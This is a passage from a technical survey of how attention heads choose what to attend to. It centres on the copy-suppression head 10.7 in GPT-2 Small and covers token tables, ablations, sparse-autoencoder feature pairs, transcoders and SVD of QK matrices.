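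These experiments show that some heads carry information that the last token alone does not contain. None of them puts a simplified vector into a head, so they do not measure how much a token-based input model would lose. Including a fixed window of previous tokens, as in the two-layer model, would help identify the word, but a sum of separate token contributions may not reproduce how MLP layers combine them. An alternative is to describe the stored vector with learned features.

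### Writing outside the embedding space

Even when an earlier head passes on just one token, it may write that token in different directions from the original embedding. Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, measured this in a three-layer toy model with eight heads per layer. The model reads vectors of 40 numbers instead of tokens and predicts the next vector in a sequence that follows the rule

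$$v_n = c\, v_{n-1} + d$$

where the number $c$ and the vector $d$ differ between sequences. An embedding matrix maps each 40-number vector into a residual stream of 128 numbers. Almost all the first-layer heads attend to the previous vector. Bhargav and Gu multiplied stream vectors by the first layer's OV matrices and removed the part of each result that lay in the space the embedding matrix can reach. On average, the remainder was 84.15% as long as the full result.

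They interpret this as 84.15% of the information that these heads move, but the figure is a ratio of lengths and is close to what chance would give. The embedding can reach at most 40 of the 128 dimensions, so the part of a random vector outside that space would have about √(88/128), or 83%, of the vector's length. The measurement is therefore consistent with heads that write in directions unrelated to the embedding space, and it does not indicate that they avoid that space.

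The same calculation would not work for GPT-2 Small, which has about 50,000 token embeddings in 768 dimensions. That many embeddings almost certainly span the whole residual stream, leaving no dimensions outside their span. A looser version can still apply, because embeddings may use some directions much more than others. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models, token embeddings lie mostly in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest for other layers.

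Scherlis's comment in Olsson and colleagues gives more direct evidence. In Redwood's two-layer models, the previous-token head's OV matrix copies the previous token into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix maps it back to the usual embedding for comparison. An input model for the key therefore has to use $W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\, e_{j-1}$. The plain embedding $e_{j-1}$ identifies the same token, but in directions that the induction head would read as the token at position $j$.

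## A full test on one late head: copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

The induction heads that Redwood tested are in a two-layer model without MLPs. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small is a harder case, because 120 heads and 10 MLPs write to the residual stream before it. McDougall and colleagues aimed to describe this head's role on ordinary web text, using input vectors that each represent a single token. They then measured how well those vectors reproduce the head's attention.

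### What the head does

When GPT-2 Small processes "All's fair in love and", its earlier layers predict "love" as the next word, copying it from earlier in the phrase. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, and the model then predicts "war". Without the head, the model predicts "love".

McDougall and colleagues call this behaviour copy suppression and divide it into three steps.

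1. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text.
2. The head attends to that earlier occurrence.
3. The head lowers the token's logit.

To see how common this is, they looked at the 5% of predictions where ablating the head raised the loss most, which account for half of the head's benefit to the model. In 80% of a sample of these, all three steps were visible: a token from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before the head, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. Because the sample includes only predictions where the head helped most, the 80% does not apply to the rest of the text.

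Most of the head's effect goes directly to the logits. Removing its direct contribution raised the average loss by 0.0102, while removing its effect through later components raised it by 0.0016. About half of this indirect effect goes through head 11.10, which also suppresses copies. An output table, which ignores later components, therefore leaves out little of what this head does.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress copies in general or only false statements. The prompts first assert a falsehood, for example that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then ask for the fact. GPT-2 gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 such prompts. When the researchers multiplied the attention that the two heads pay to the false word by ten, the number rose to 5,274. But when the prompt asserted the truth instead,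 the same change made the model give the true answer less than 70% of the time. The heads evidently suppress what the model is about to copy, whether or not it is true.

Head 10.7 is probably unusually easy to describe. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected the features that each head in GPT-2 Small writes and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles.

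### One vector for the text, another for the prediction

McDougall and colleagues use the effective embedding $m_t$, the first MLP layer's output for token $t$ on its own, as the key and value input. They use the unembedding vector $u_t$, the row of $W_U$ for token $t$, as the query input.

The reason for using $u_t$ is that if the model stopped at layer 10, the logit of token $t$ would be the dot product of $u_t$ with the normalised stream. A stream that strongly predicts "love" must therefore have a large component along the unembedding vector of "love". This common way of reading predictions from the middle of a model is called the logit lens.

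The two choices give two token tables:

$$T_{OV} = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E), \qquad T_{QK} = W_U\, W_{QK}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

In $T_{QK}$, each row is a token that the model may be about to predict, and each column is a token in the text. The token at the attending position isn't used. In the phrase about love and war, that token is "and", while the relevant entry pairs "love" as the prediction with "love" in the text.

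Unlike an embedding, this query depends on the context. To know which unembedding vector to use at "and", one has to run the model's first ten layers and see what they predict. The table shows how the head responds to a prediction, but not when that prediction will arise. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain precisely when or how strongly the head acts in different contexts.

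The real stream at "and" also supports several candidates for the next word at once, and it contains a lot of information unrelated to the next word.

### The output table

If the head suppresses the tokens it attends to, each diagonal entry of $T_{OV}$ should be among the most negative in its column. The diagonal entry is among the ten most negative for 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%.

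Many of the exceptions are function words, such as "of", "that", "their" and "the". Their unembedding vectors tend to be shorter than average, and an earlier occurrence is little reason to predict them again, so the head may have nothing to correct.

In the OpenWebText pairs where the head gave the source token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time. That is a small drop, given that the table leaves out layers 1 to 9.

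The source token was the most suppressed token in about 36% of pairs and ranked second to tenth in another 42%. When it did not come first, the top token was usually a variant of it. By a fixed set of rules, 90% of these cases involved a difference in capitals, a leading space, a plural, a shared root or a split word. For instance, the head suppresses "prison" most after attending to "prisons", and suppresses "Berkeley" most after attending to "keley", the end of the name when it is split into tokens.

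Similar words have similar vectors, so some of this would happen in any head that suppresses copies. But the average cosine similarity between the source token and the related token that ranked first was only 0.520. McDougall and colleagues therefore suggest that the head suppresses a family of related tokens rather than a single token. The strict diagonal test undercounts this behaviour.

The MAPS method independently supports the output table. Without running the model on any text, Elhelo and Geva classified both 10.7 and 11.10 as heads that suppress name copying, and all three name movers as heads that copy names. This matches what Wang and colleagues had found from the heads' behaviour in the indirect object task.

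### The attention table and its control

In $T_{QK}$, 95.72% of the diagonal entries are the largest in their row, so when the query is a token's unembedding vector, such as that of "love", the highest-scoring of all 50,257 tokens is almost always that same token.

Because GPT-2 shares one matrix between embedding and unembedding, a head that merely matched similar vectors might produce the same result.

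The control table uses the effective embedding on both sides. A token's query and key are therefore the same vector, which should be ideal for a head that matches similar vectors, but the diagonal entries ranked much lower. The 2024 version of the study by McDougall and colleagues gives the median ranks and those of head 3.0, the duplicate-token head.

| Query | Key | Head 10.7 | Head 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
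| Unembedding | Effective embedding | 1 | about 1,900 |
| Effective embedding | Effective embedding | 64 to 79 | 2 |
| Unembedding | Raw embedding | 166 | 3,491 |
| Effective embedding | Raw embedding | over 4,000 | over 8,000 |

The third row is a second check on the similarity explanation, because its query and key are identical apart from a rescaling in the final LayerNorm. If head 10.7 worked by matching similar vectors, it should do very well on this pair, but its median rank is 166. It reaches a median of 1 only when the key has been through the first MLP. The QK circuit therefore matches two different representations of the same token, one for predicted words and one for words in the text.

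The control rules out similarity as the main explanation, but the head may still have a weaker preference for copies of the current token. A random table would have a median rank of about 25,000, so a median rank of 64 to 79 is still very high, and a head with no tendency to match the current token would not reach it.

For head 10.7, it makes almost no difference whether the effective embedding used as the key is $m_t$ alone or $e_t + m_t$, which adds the raw embedding. The team describes both versions in a note on the published results, and their median ranks differ by at most one place.

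### Projecting the keys

Both tables describe what the head would do if it received these vectors. To check how close the vectors are to its real input, McDougall and colleagues returned to the 5% of predictions where the head is most useful. For each prediction, they picked the two tokens the head attended to most, excluding the start-of-text token. They applied the projection test on the key side, keeping only the component along the token's effective embedding.

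Attention on these tokens had averaged 0.21. The median change was a drop of 0.09, and in a quarter of cases attention fell by 0.19 or more. The team concluded that the effective embedding "does not faithfully capture the model's attention".

These changes are easier to interpret as changes in attention scores. If a token's attention falls from 0.21 to 0.12 and the scores of all other keys stay the same, its own score has dropped by about 0.67. The effective embedding therefore accounts for part of the match, and other parts of the key-side stream add a moderate amount.

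### The context-free residual state

Something in the real key is missing from $m_t$. It could be context, or it could be more information about the same token that MLPs 1 to 9 and the heads between them have computed.

McDougall and colleagues separated these possibilities with an input they call the context-free residual state. They ran the model with every attention weight set to zero except those on the current token and the start-of-text token, so no information could arrive from the rest of the text. They then used the residual stream vector just before layer 10 in place of the effective embedding.

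Layer by layer, and leaving out normalisation and biases, the state $c^l$ of a token grows as follows:

$$a^l = \sum_h W^h_{OV}\left(\alpha^h\, c^{\,l} + \beta^h\, b^{\,l}\right), \qquad c^{\,l+1} = c^{\,l} + a^l + \text{MLP}_l\!\left(c^{\,l} + a^l\right)$$

Here $b^l$ is the state of the start-of-text token at the same layer, and $\alpha^h$ and $\beta^h$ are the weights that head $h$ gives to the current token and to the start-of-text token. The recursion begins with the token's embedding plus its position vector.

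Keeping the start-of-text token matters because many heads in GPT-2 give it a large share of their attention when their usual function doesn't apply. Blocking it would force those heads to put all their weight on the current token, which rarely happens on real text, so the later MLPs would receive unusual inputs.

One way to get such a state is to run the model on just two tokens, the start-of-text marker and the token of interest. The second position can attend only to the marker and to itself, so nothing needs blocking. Covering the whole vocabulary takes about 50,000 of these short runs, after which one can build an attention table as before. Strictly, the result applies only to the second position in a text, because the state also depends on GPT-2's position vectors.

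With the context-free state, the median change in attention was −0.06 instead of −0.09. For a token that starts at 0.21, this means its attention score falls by about 0.41 instead of 0.67. So the effective embedding was partly lacking further processing of the same token. The rest of the shortfall must come from the surrounding text, or from a difference between how the model processes a token in isolation and in a sentence. When an MLP receives context along with the token, even the part of its output that seems to depend only on the token may change.

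The comparison covers only the two most-attended tokens where the head is most useful. The team did not report how the whole attention pattern or the model's output changes when every key is a context-free state.

### Attention from predictions alone

The simplified input worked less well for queries than for keys. McDougall and colleagues first repeated the projection test, replacing the query with its component along the unembedding vector of the token that receives attention. Attention again fell a lot in many cases.

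They then used the same idea for the head's entire attention pattern. Let $u_j$ be the unembedding vector of the token at position $j$. Apart from normalisation, the simplified score is

$$\hat s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\left(\frac{x_i^\top u_j}{u_j^\top u_j}\right) u_j^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

The bracket measures how strongly the model predicts token $j$ at position $i$. The remaining factor is the score the head gives this token when it is the prediction. Each key gets its own simplified query because each key has its own unembedding vector. The values are the real ones, and the keys appear to be as well.

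This recovered 25% of the KL divergence that ablating the head causes. If the head's attention depended only on how strongly the model predicts each earlier token, measured along the direction the output layer uses, the figure should have been close to 100%.

The team found that many of the worst failures involved proper nouns. The real head gave its highest attention to a capitalised word nine times as often as the simplified head did. They made two changes.

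- They projected the query onto the space spanned by the unembedding vectors of all related tokens, so that a prediction of "Berkeley" could also draw attention to "keley".
- They fitted two numbers for every token in the vocabulary, one that multiplies its attention score and one that is added to it.

With both changes, the simplified attention recovered 61% on texts that they had not used for fitting.

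The improvement is hard to interpret because it reflects both changes at once. The first loosens the original idea, while the second adds about 100,000 fitted numbers. The added constant can make a token attract attention even when the model is not predicting it, which is no longer copy suppression. For example, it could restore a high baseline for the start-of-text token. The team did not report separate scores, so the 61% is an upper limit on what the unembedding directions alone contributed in this test.

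McDougall and colleagues draw two conclusions that are in tension. They state that the result "clearly shows that L10H7 has other important functions". But they also examined the 57 predictions out of 6,000 where the simplified head changed the output most, and in 39 of them the real head attended most to a capitalised word. They take this as a sign that the projection misses cases of copy suppression, not that the head is doing another job. The second conclusion has more direct support, but that evidence covers only the largest errors, and many small errors could have a different cause.

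None of these experiments used the simplified query, key and value together. For the induction heads, the joint score was well below each separate score, so replacing head 10.7's full input would probably recover less than 61%.

### What the 76.9% measures

The study's best-known figure is in its abstract, which reports that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's impact. The team measured this with what it calls the copy-suppression-preserving ablation, which is designed to delete everything the head does except suppress copies. Both of the ablation's two parts work on what the head writes.

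- The attention part ranks the tokens in the text by how strongly the model predicts them at the current position, according to the logit lens. It keeps the contributions of the top 5% and replaces all others with their averages.
- The output part projects each remaining contribution onto the unembedding vector of its own source token, and keeps it only if the result is negative.

In symbols, with $S_i$ for the positions that pass the filter and $\bar r$ for an average contribution, the ablated head writes

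$$\hat h_i = \sum_{j \in S_i} \min\!\left(0,\; A_{ij}\,\frac{u_j^\top W_{OV}\, x_j}{u_j^\top u_j}\right) u_j \;+\; \sum_{j \notin S_i} \bar r$$

This formula uses the model's actual attention weight $A_{ij}$ and stream vector $x_j$. Neither the effective embedding nor the unembedding query is used to calculate attention. The ablation therefore checks where the head's effect comes from and in which direction it points, but not whether a simplified input would produce the same attention.

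Suppose the head gives 30% of its attention to "love" in a text of 200 tokens. The filter keeps the ten most strongly predicted tokens. If "love" is one of them, the ablated head still suppresses it with the full 30%. An input model might predict only 5% attention, which would weaken the suppression to a sixth if the ablation used it. But the ablation never uses the predicted attention, so the score would be the same whether the input model predicted 5% or 30%.

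When applied separately, the attention part preserves 95.2% of the effect and the output part preserves 81.1%. The product of the two is 77.2%, close to the combined score. The head's effect is concentrated on tokens that the model is about to predict, and most of the loss comes from reducing each contribution to a single direction. Some of the lost effect is probably also copy suppression, since the head often suppresses a token related to the source token more than the source token itself.

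The gap between the 95.2% and the 25%, which both concern attention, is the most useful result for anyone who wants to use an input model. Knowing which tokens the model predicts is enough to locate nearly all of the head's effect, but computing how much attention each token gets takes much more than the size of those predictions along the unembedding vectors. A filter can only remove contributions, while a recomputed pattern can also send attention to tokens that the real head ignores, which changes the output in ways that ablating the head would not.

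The ablation does best on the predictions that change most when the head is removed, preserving 88.1% of the head's effect in the top 1% of them.

### Other measures and other heads

The ablation's 76.9% on KL divergence compares with 82% on net loss and 45% on absolute change in loss.

The absolute score is low partly because the head hurts the model's prediction almost as often as it helps. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 of GPT-2 Small also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions.

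KL divergence also gives little weight to low-probability tokens. Suppose the head lowers the right token's probability from 0.0010 to 0.0006. The loss on that token rises by 0.51, but the KL divergence from removing the head is only about 0.0001. The ablation is likely to miss such an effect because it keeps contributions only from tokens that the model predicts relatively strongly, and KL divergence barely penalises this omission. On the 1% of predictions with the largest changes in loss, the score on absolute change rises from 45% to 73.3%, so the low average comes mainly from the many predictions where the head makes little difference.

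Head 10.7 had the highest score of any head in layers 9 to 11, but many of the others also exceeded 50%. Any head that attends mostly to tokens the model is predicting will keep most of its effect under the attention filter, whether it raises the logits of those tokens, as a name mover does, or lowers them. Perhaps 50% should therefore count as a baseline, which would make head 10.7's 76.9% much less impressive.

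Recomputing attention from the unembedding vectors is a stricter test and might separate the heads better. The 2024 version mentions ongoing work on such tests and predicts that other heads will score lower, but gives no results.

### The rest of the query

If the query's component along the unembedding vector accounts for only part of the attention, the perpendicular component must matter too. McDougall and colleagues examined the perpendicular component most closely in the indirect object task, where head 10.7 attends to the correct name and suppresses it, but not enough to change the model's answer.

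They wrote the head's preference for the correct name (IO) over the first mention of the other name (S1) as a difference between two scores:

$$\Delta s = q^\top W_{QK}\,(k_{\text{IO}} - k_{\text{S1}})$$

Here $q$ and $k$ are the stream vectors on the query and key sides. The expression is bilinear, so it splits into one term for each pair of earlier components. The largest terms paired name movers 9.9 and 9.6 on the query side with the first MLP on the key side. This supports the general account, in which the head reads a name that an earlier head has copied and matches it with the first MLP's version of the same name.

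Next they split each name mover's output into a part parallel to the correct name's unembedding vector and a part perpendicular to it. For both name movers, the perpendicular part contributed slightly more to the preference than the parallel part, so an input model that keeps only the unembedding vector loses slightly more than half of the signal from these heads.

The parallel part has its own effect. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attended more to the correct name both when the researchers added extra copies of head 9.9's output to the query and when they added only the part along the unembedding vector. The name movers' full output accounts for nearly all of the preference. After the researchers replaced it with output from sentences about unrelated names, head 10.7 gave the correct name only 0.08 more attention than the other name, and head 11.10 only 0.0006 more.

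This dependence also explains some of the self-repair in the task. When the name movers are removed, heads 10.7 and 11.10 have less of a prediction to suppress, so they lower the correct name's logit less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later components to these two heads.

They say they do not know what the perpendicular component represents, but they argue that it isn't evidence that the head does a separate job. They ran two interventions on the same web text examples, one keeping only the parallel part of the query and the other keeping only the perpendicular part. If the head sometimes attended to a token for an unrelated reason, keeping only the parallel part would remove most of the attention in those cases, while keeping only the perpendicular part would leave it almost unchanged. Few examples fit this pattern. In general, when one intervention reduced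 attention a lot, the other did too.

The test supports the researchers' reading, but only for tokens that receive a lot of attention where the head is most useful, and they had already found that most of those cases were copy suppression. The sample would have missed a second function that helps a little on many ordinary tokens.

The perpendicular part may hold the unembedding vectors of related tokens. A model that predicts "prison" is also likely to give some probability to "prisons", whose vector points in a partly different direction. The first of the two changes behind the 61% score allows for this, but its separate effect is unknown. Alternatively, copying heads may write a signal in directions that the output layer hardly uses, and head 10.7 may have learned to read it. The previous-token heads in Redwood's two-layer models do something similar when they copy a token into a new subspace.

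If copying heads do write such a signal, a better query would be what a copying head actually writes for the token. McDougall and colleagues built that table for the name movers, though for a different purpose:

$$M = \text{MLP}_0(W_E)^\top\, W_{OV}^{\text{mover}\,\top}\, W_{QK}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

This is query composition. Both indices are tokens, and the name mover's whole output, including the perpendicular part, replaces the unembedding vector. Across 141 names, heads 10.7 and 11.10 had a median diagonal rank of 1 with every name mover that comes before them. Head 10.10, one of the backup heads that take over when the name movers fail, had medians of 136 and 138, so it typically attends to the name that a name mover has copied less than to almost any other name.

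The table covers only names and a few copying heads, and ranking first among 141 names is much easier than ranking first among 50,257 tokens. Nobody appears to have measured how much of head 10.7's attention on real text this query would recover.

### The 2024 version and other models

The study first appeared in 2023. The published version has the same figures for both token tables, both projection tests, the attention recomputed from unembedding vectors, and the ablation. It mainly adds the median ranks and an analysis of Llama-2.

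McDougall and colleagues found heads in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 that suppress copies on ordinary text. The clearest examples were 26.28 and 30.24. These heads affected the logits much less than head 10.7 did. The team suggests that models with more heads spread the behaviour among them. In the indirect object task, the Llama-2 heads did not divide clearly into those that raise the correct name and those that lower it. These results come from running the models on text, so they don't show whether the unembedding vector is a good query for any of these heads.

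Attention heads can behave similarly but use different inputs. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small model in which one head copies tokens and another suppresses copies of the same tokens. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't read what the copying head has written. Its query must come from something other than the copied prediction, even though its output looks much like that of head 10.7.

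In larger language models, the order in which heads develop during training fits the idea that suppression responds to copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracked Pythia models' performance on the indirect object task during training. For a time early in training, the models prefer the wrong name, the one that occurs twice, because some heads already copy it. At that stage, the head that later suppresses this name in the 160-million-parameter model gives it less than 1% of its attention. Across three model sizes, giving the early model the suppressing head's final weights recovered 35% to 68% of the total improvement in the preference for the correct name.

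The transplant worked in a model whose other components were still early in training, so that model's residual stream must already have contained some of what the finished head reads. The experiment does not show whether this was the unembedding vector of the repeated name or another part of the copying heads' output.

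## Describing the input by learned features and weight directions

When McDougall and colleagues computed head 10.7's attention from unembedding vectors, they recovered only 25% of the head's effect and could not say what the rest of the query represents. Two other approaches don't require a researcher to guess the right vector for each token. One writes the real residual stream as a sum of features learned from data, and the other uses the head's weights to find the few directions that determine its score.

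### Scores as sums over feature pairs

A sparse autoencoder splits each stream vector into features:

$$x_i = \sum_a z_{i,a}\, d_a + b + r_i$$

Here $z_{i,a}$ is the activity of feature $a$ at position $i$, which is zero for most features, and $d_a$ is the feature's direction. The vector $b$ is a constant, and $r_i$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the stream that the autoencoder misses. With the normalisation scale held fixed, putting this sum on both sides of the attention score gives

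$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \sum_{a}\sum_{c} z_{i,a}\, z_{j,c}\; d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_c \;+\; \text{bias terms} \;+\; \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The bias terms pair $b$ with the features or with itself, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ collects every term that contains an error vector. The coefficients $d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_c$ come from the weights, so only the activities depend on the text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* treats these coefficients as a head's potential for attention, which the activities scale up or down.

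These coefficients form a table like a token table, with features in place of tokens. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this idea to layer 13 of Gemma 2 with about 16,000 features, which makes more than 250 million pairs. On a given text, few of them matter. If 50 features are active at each of two positions, the score between them has 2,500 feature-pair terms, and most may be close to zero. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) plots the coefficients for the features active at two positions in an example text, and one pair is much stronger than all the others. (A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers at once.)

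The same paper splits every query and key into an average part and a specific part, which divides the attention score into four terms. Softmax cancels the two terms that contain the average key. Of the remaining two, the term with the average query shows which tokens attract attention regardless of the query, and the term with the specific query shows which query-key combinations produce attention.

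Reconstruction error affects an attention score at both the query and key positions. Suppose the features account for 80% of what a head reads at each position, and the errors contribute in the same direction. Pairs of features then account for $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of the score. The other 36% comes from uninterpretable terms that include at least one error vector.

### Tracing features through MLPs

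Feature pairs explain a score in terms of what is in the residual stream at two positions, but not how it got there, which was partly through MLP layers. With one autoencoder before an MLP and another after it, a researcher can measure how an earlier feature affects a later one on a particular text. The effect may not hold on other texts, because the MLP's response to a change in its input depends on the rest of the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an early feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one text. This doesn't show whether a feature for English surnames would activate the same later feature on another text.

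They solve this by replacing the MLP with a transcoder:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the squared difference from the MLP's output plus a penalty on the total activity, so few features are active at once. Each feature has an encoder vector $f^{\text{enc}}$, which reads from the stream, and a decoder vector $f^{\text{dec}}$, which writes to it. Ignoring normalisation, feature $a$ in one layer contributes this much to the input of feature $c$ in a later layer at the same position:

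$$z_a \left(f^{\text{dec}}_a \cdot f^{\text{enc}}_c\right)$$

The bracket is the same for every text. To trace a contribution from position $j$ to position $i$ through an attention head, one inserts the head's OV circuit and its attention weight:

$$A_{ij}\; z_{j,a}\left(f^{\text{enc}\,\top}_c\, W_{OV}\, f^{\text{dec}}_a\right)$$

Raw token embeddings are still useful because taking the dot product of each one with a feature's encoder vector shows which tokens would activate the feature directly. For one feature in GPT-2 Small's first MLP, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

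In a blind test on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a recognisable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features, so they saw no sign that transcoders make features harder to interpret. However, transcoders add their own error because they only approximate the MLPs they replace.

The formula for tracing through a head takes the attention weights $A_{ij}$ as fixed values from the recorded run, so it does not explain why the head attended to a given position. Graphs built this way are incomplete wherever that is the important step. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". A graph with frozen attention shows a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but the connection would be the same whether the heads attended there because the word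 follows "Aunt", because it is a name, or for any other reason.

### Feature pairs in Claude

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by computing the feature-pair terms for the heads that carry each connection. To find those heads, they split the connection between two features in adjacent layers into one term per head. Each term depends on activity, the OV circuit and the attention weight, as in the transcoder formula.

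The layers have to be adjacent because the number of paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. As a result, the traced effects through MLPs may hold only for the prompt at hand, a problem that transcoders solve. One alternative they tried was the multitoken transcoder, described in an update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. It imitates an attention layer with features that each move between positions through their own weighted combination of heads. With this method, errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the results.

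For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copy the name responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues then scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", only on the key side of the chosen heads, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that the other heads compensate when their attention isn't frozen.

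On a longer version of the prompt, with "Aunt Mary Sue", the same heads make two separate matches. Features for "Mary" on the query side interact with features for "token after Mary" on the key side, which is the standard induction match. Features for names of aunts and uncles also interact with each other across the two positions. The cross terms between the two matches are weak. An input model built from the previous token would include only the first match.

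In another case, Claude is asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the colour fits, and others when it doesn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to distinguish $18+5=23$ from $18+6=23$.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) offers some support from a model retrained to have sparse attention. On a prompt for the opposite of "large", five query–key pairs in late layers carry 80% of the total attribution from features for "large" to the output "small". Features for "opposite" and "large" drive the keys. Kamath and colleagues had studied a similar prompt in French, where weakening "opposite" features on the query side made Claude predict synonyms of "small" instead of "large".

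These examples are all single prompts. Changing a feature and observing the answer gives good evidence about those prompts, but it doesn't measure how much of a head's attention on ordinary text the readable feature pairs explain. Kamath and colleagues do not expect the heads to play only the roles they had in the examples. The Transformer Circuits Thread article on HeadVis, a tool for inspecting heads, likewise warns that a head's behaviour can look quite different on a broad sample than on a specific dataset.

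Feature-pair terms also explain one score at a time, but the softmax makes the attention pattern depend on the scores at all positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the other scores, but have no automatic way to find the important negative terms. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) measures each feature's effect on the whole attention pattern. It removes the feature from the query side or from all the keys, recomputes the pattern, and takes the KL divergence from the original. This requires recomputing the pattern once per feature, while the feature-pair terms come from a single run.

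### Singular directions of the QK matrix

The other approach needs no learned features. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The vectors $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and so are the $v_k$. The singular values $\sigma_k$ are positive strengths. Putting this into the attention score gives

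$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{k=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} (x_i^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_j)$$

For a head in GPT-2 Small, this is a sum of 64 terms, compared with the 17,424 pairs of input parts for head 10.7. It has no error term because the head cannot respond to anything outside these directions. But the directions have no labels, and computing the sum still requires the real stream vectors.

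Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, first used SVD to find signals between attention heads, though researchers had applied it to transformer weights before. They started from Elhage and colleagues' composition score, but in GPT-2 Small, heads known to work together did not reliably score higher than random pairs. So they split the earlier head's OV matrix into its 64 singular components and scored each one separately.

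Head 8.6 is one of the four heads that steer name movers away from the wrong name. One of its components, when paired with name mover 9.9, scored five standard deviations above the average for the head's components. The other three heads also had one dominant component each. Deleting a head's dominant component from the weights reduced head 9.9's preference for the right name by 7% to 14%, except for head 7.3, where the preference hardly changed.

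Merullo and colleagues also replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with multiples of its dominant direction. Large values in one direction made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and large values in the other made it avoid the second. This happened whatever the names were, so the signal indicates a position. To test its effect on the model's output, they transferred activity in these directions between nearly identical prompts. This reduced the correct name's lead by 97.5%, but changed the model's answer in only 35% of cases. A direction optimised for the purpose reduced the lead by 111.5% and changed the answer in 45.1% of cases.

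The same directions matter in a task where the model reads a list of objects and must name the one missing from a shorter list. With three objects, GPT-2 Small was right 64% of the time. Setting three of the components to values chosen for the position of the correct object raised accuracy to 86%. Choosing these values required knowing the answer, so the result shows what the directions can control but doesn't show how the model normally uses them.

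Their method worked for query and value composition but not for key composition, which they tested on previous-token and induction heads. It also could not handle the queries and keys of models with rotary encoding.

### Why so few directions are enough

If a head attends because of a few features, a few singular directions might carry most of the score, though the algebra doesn't guarantee this. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, looked for conditions under which it happens. They trained a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions and one attention head, which had to attend whenever feature 0 was in the query and feature 1 was in the key. After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value, and its two singular directions lined up with those two features.

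They also proved a version of this result. If a head should attend only when feature $x_1$ is in the query and $y_1$ is in the key, training leads to a matrix of rank one with

$$u_1 \propto (XX^\top)^{-1} x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto (YY^\top)^{-1} y_1$$

The columns of $X$ and $Y$ are all the features that can occur on the two sides. If features are spread evenly in every direction, the inverse matrices only rescale, so the singular directions match the features exactly. If features cluster in some directions, the singular directions tilt away from those directions. With clustering close to the highest level measured in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity in the toy model stayed above 0.75. The singular directions align less completely with the features when a head has to respond to more features than it has dimensions, because some features then share a direction.

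The true features of a real model are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested the consequence that few SVD terms should account for a head's preference for a token. They measured this preference as the token's score minus the average score of all the other tokens, then found the smallest number of terms that add up to at least that amount. This number was usually one to four for heads in Pythia-160M's indirect object circuit, and it fell during training. In GPT-2, it was also small in most cases across 128 prompts.

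A low count means a few terms are large enough to explain the preference, but the rest may not be negligible. For example, if a preference of 5 is the sum of terms of 6, 3 and −4, the count is one because the first term alone is enough, even though the other two are far from zero.

Randomly rotating the singular directions while keeping the singular values unchanged made the terms much less concentrated, so the specific directions matter, not just the singular values. The largest terms often had some of the smallest singular values, which can happen when the stream vectors have large projections onto those directions. The usual way of simplifying a matrix, which keeps the components with the largest singular values, could therefore delete the signal.

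### Circuits for individual prompts

The next step is to find which earlier component wrote the signal in each direction. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced parts of the indirect object circuit this way and found redundant paths that earlier studies had missed. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a more precise version of this method, ACC++.

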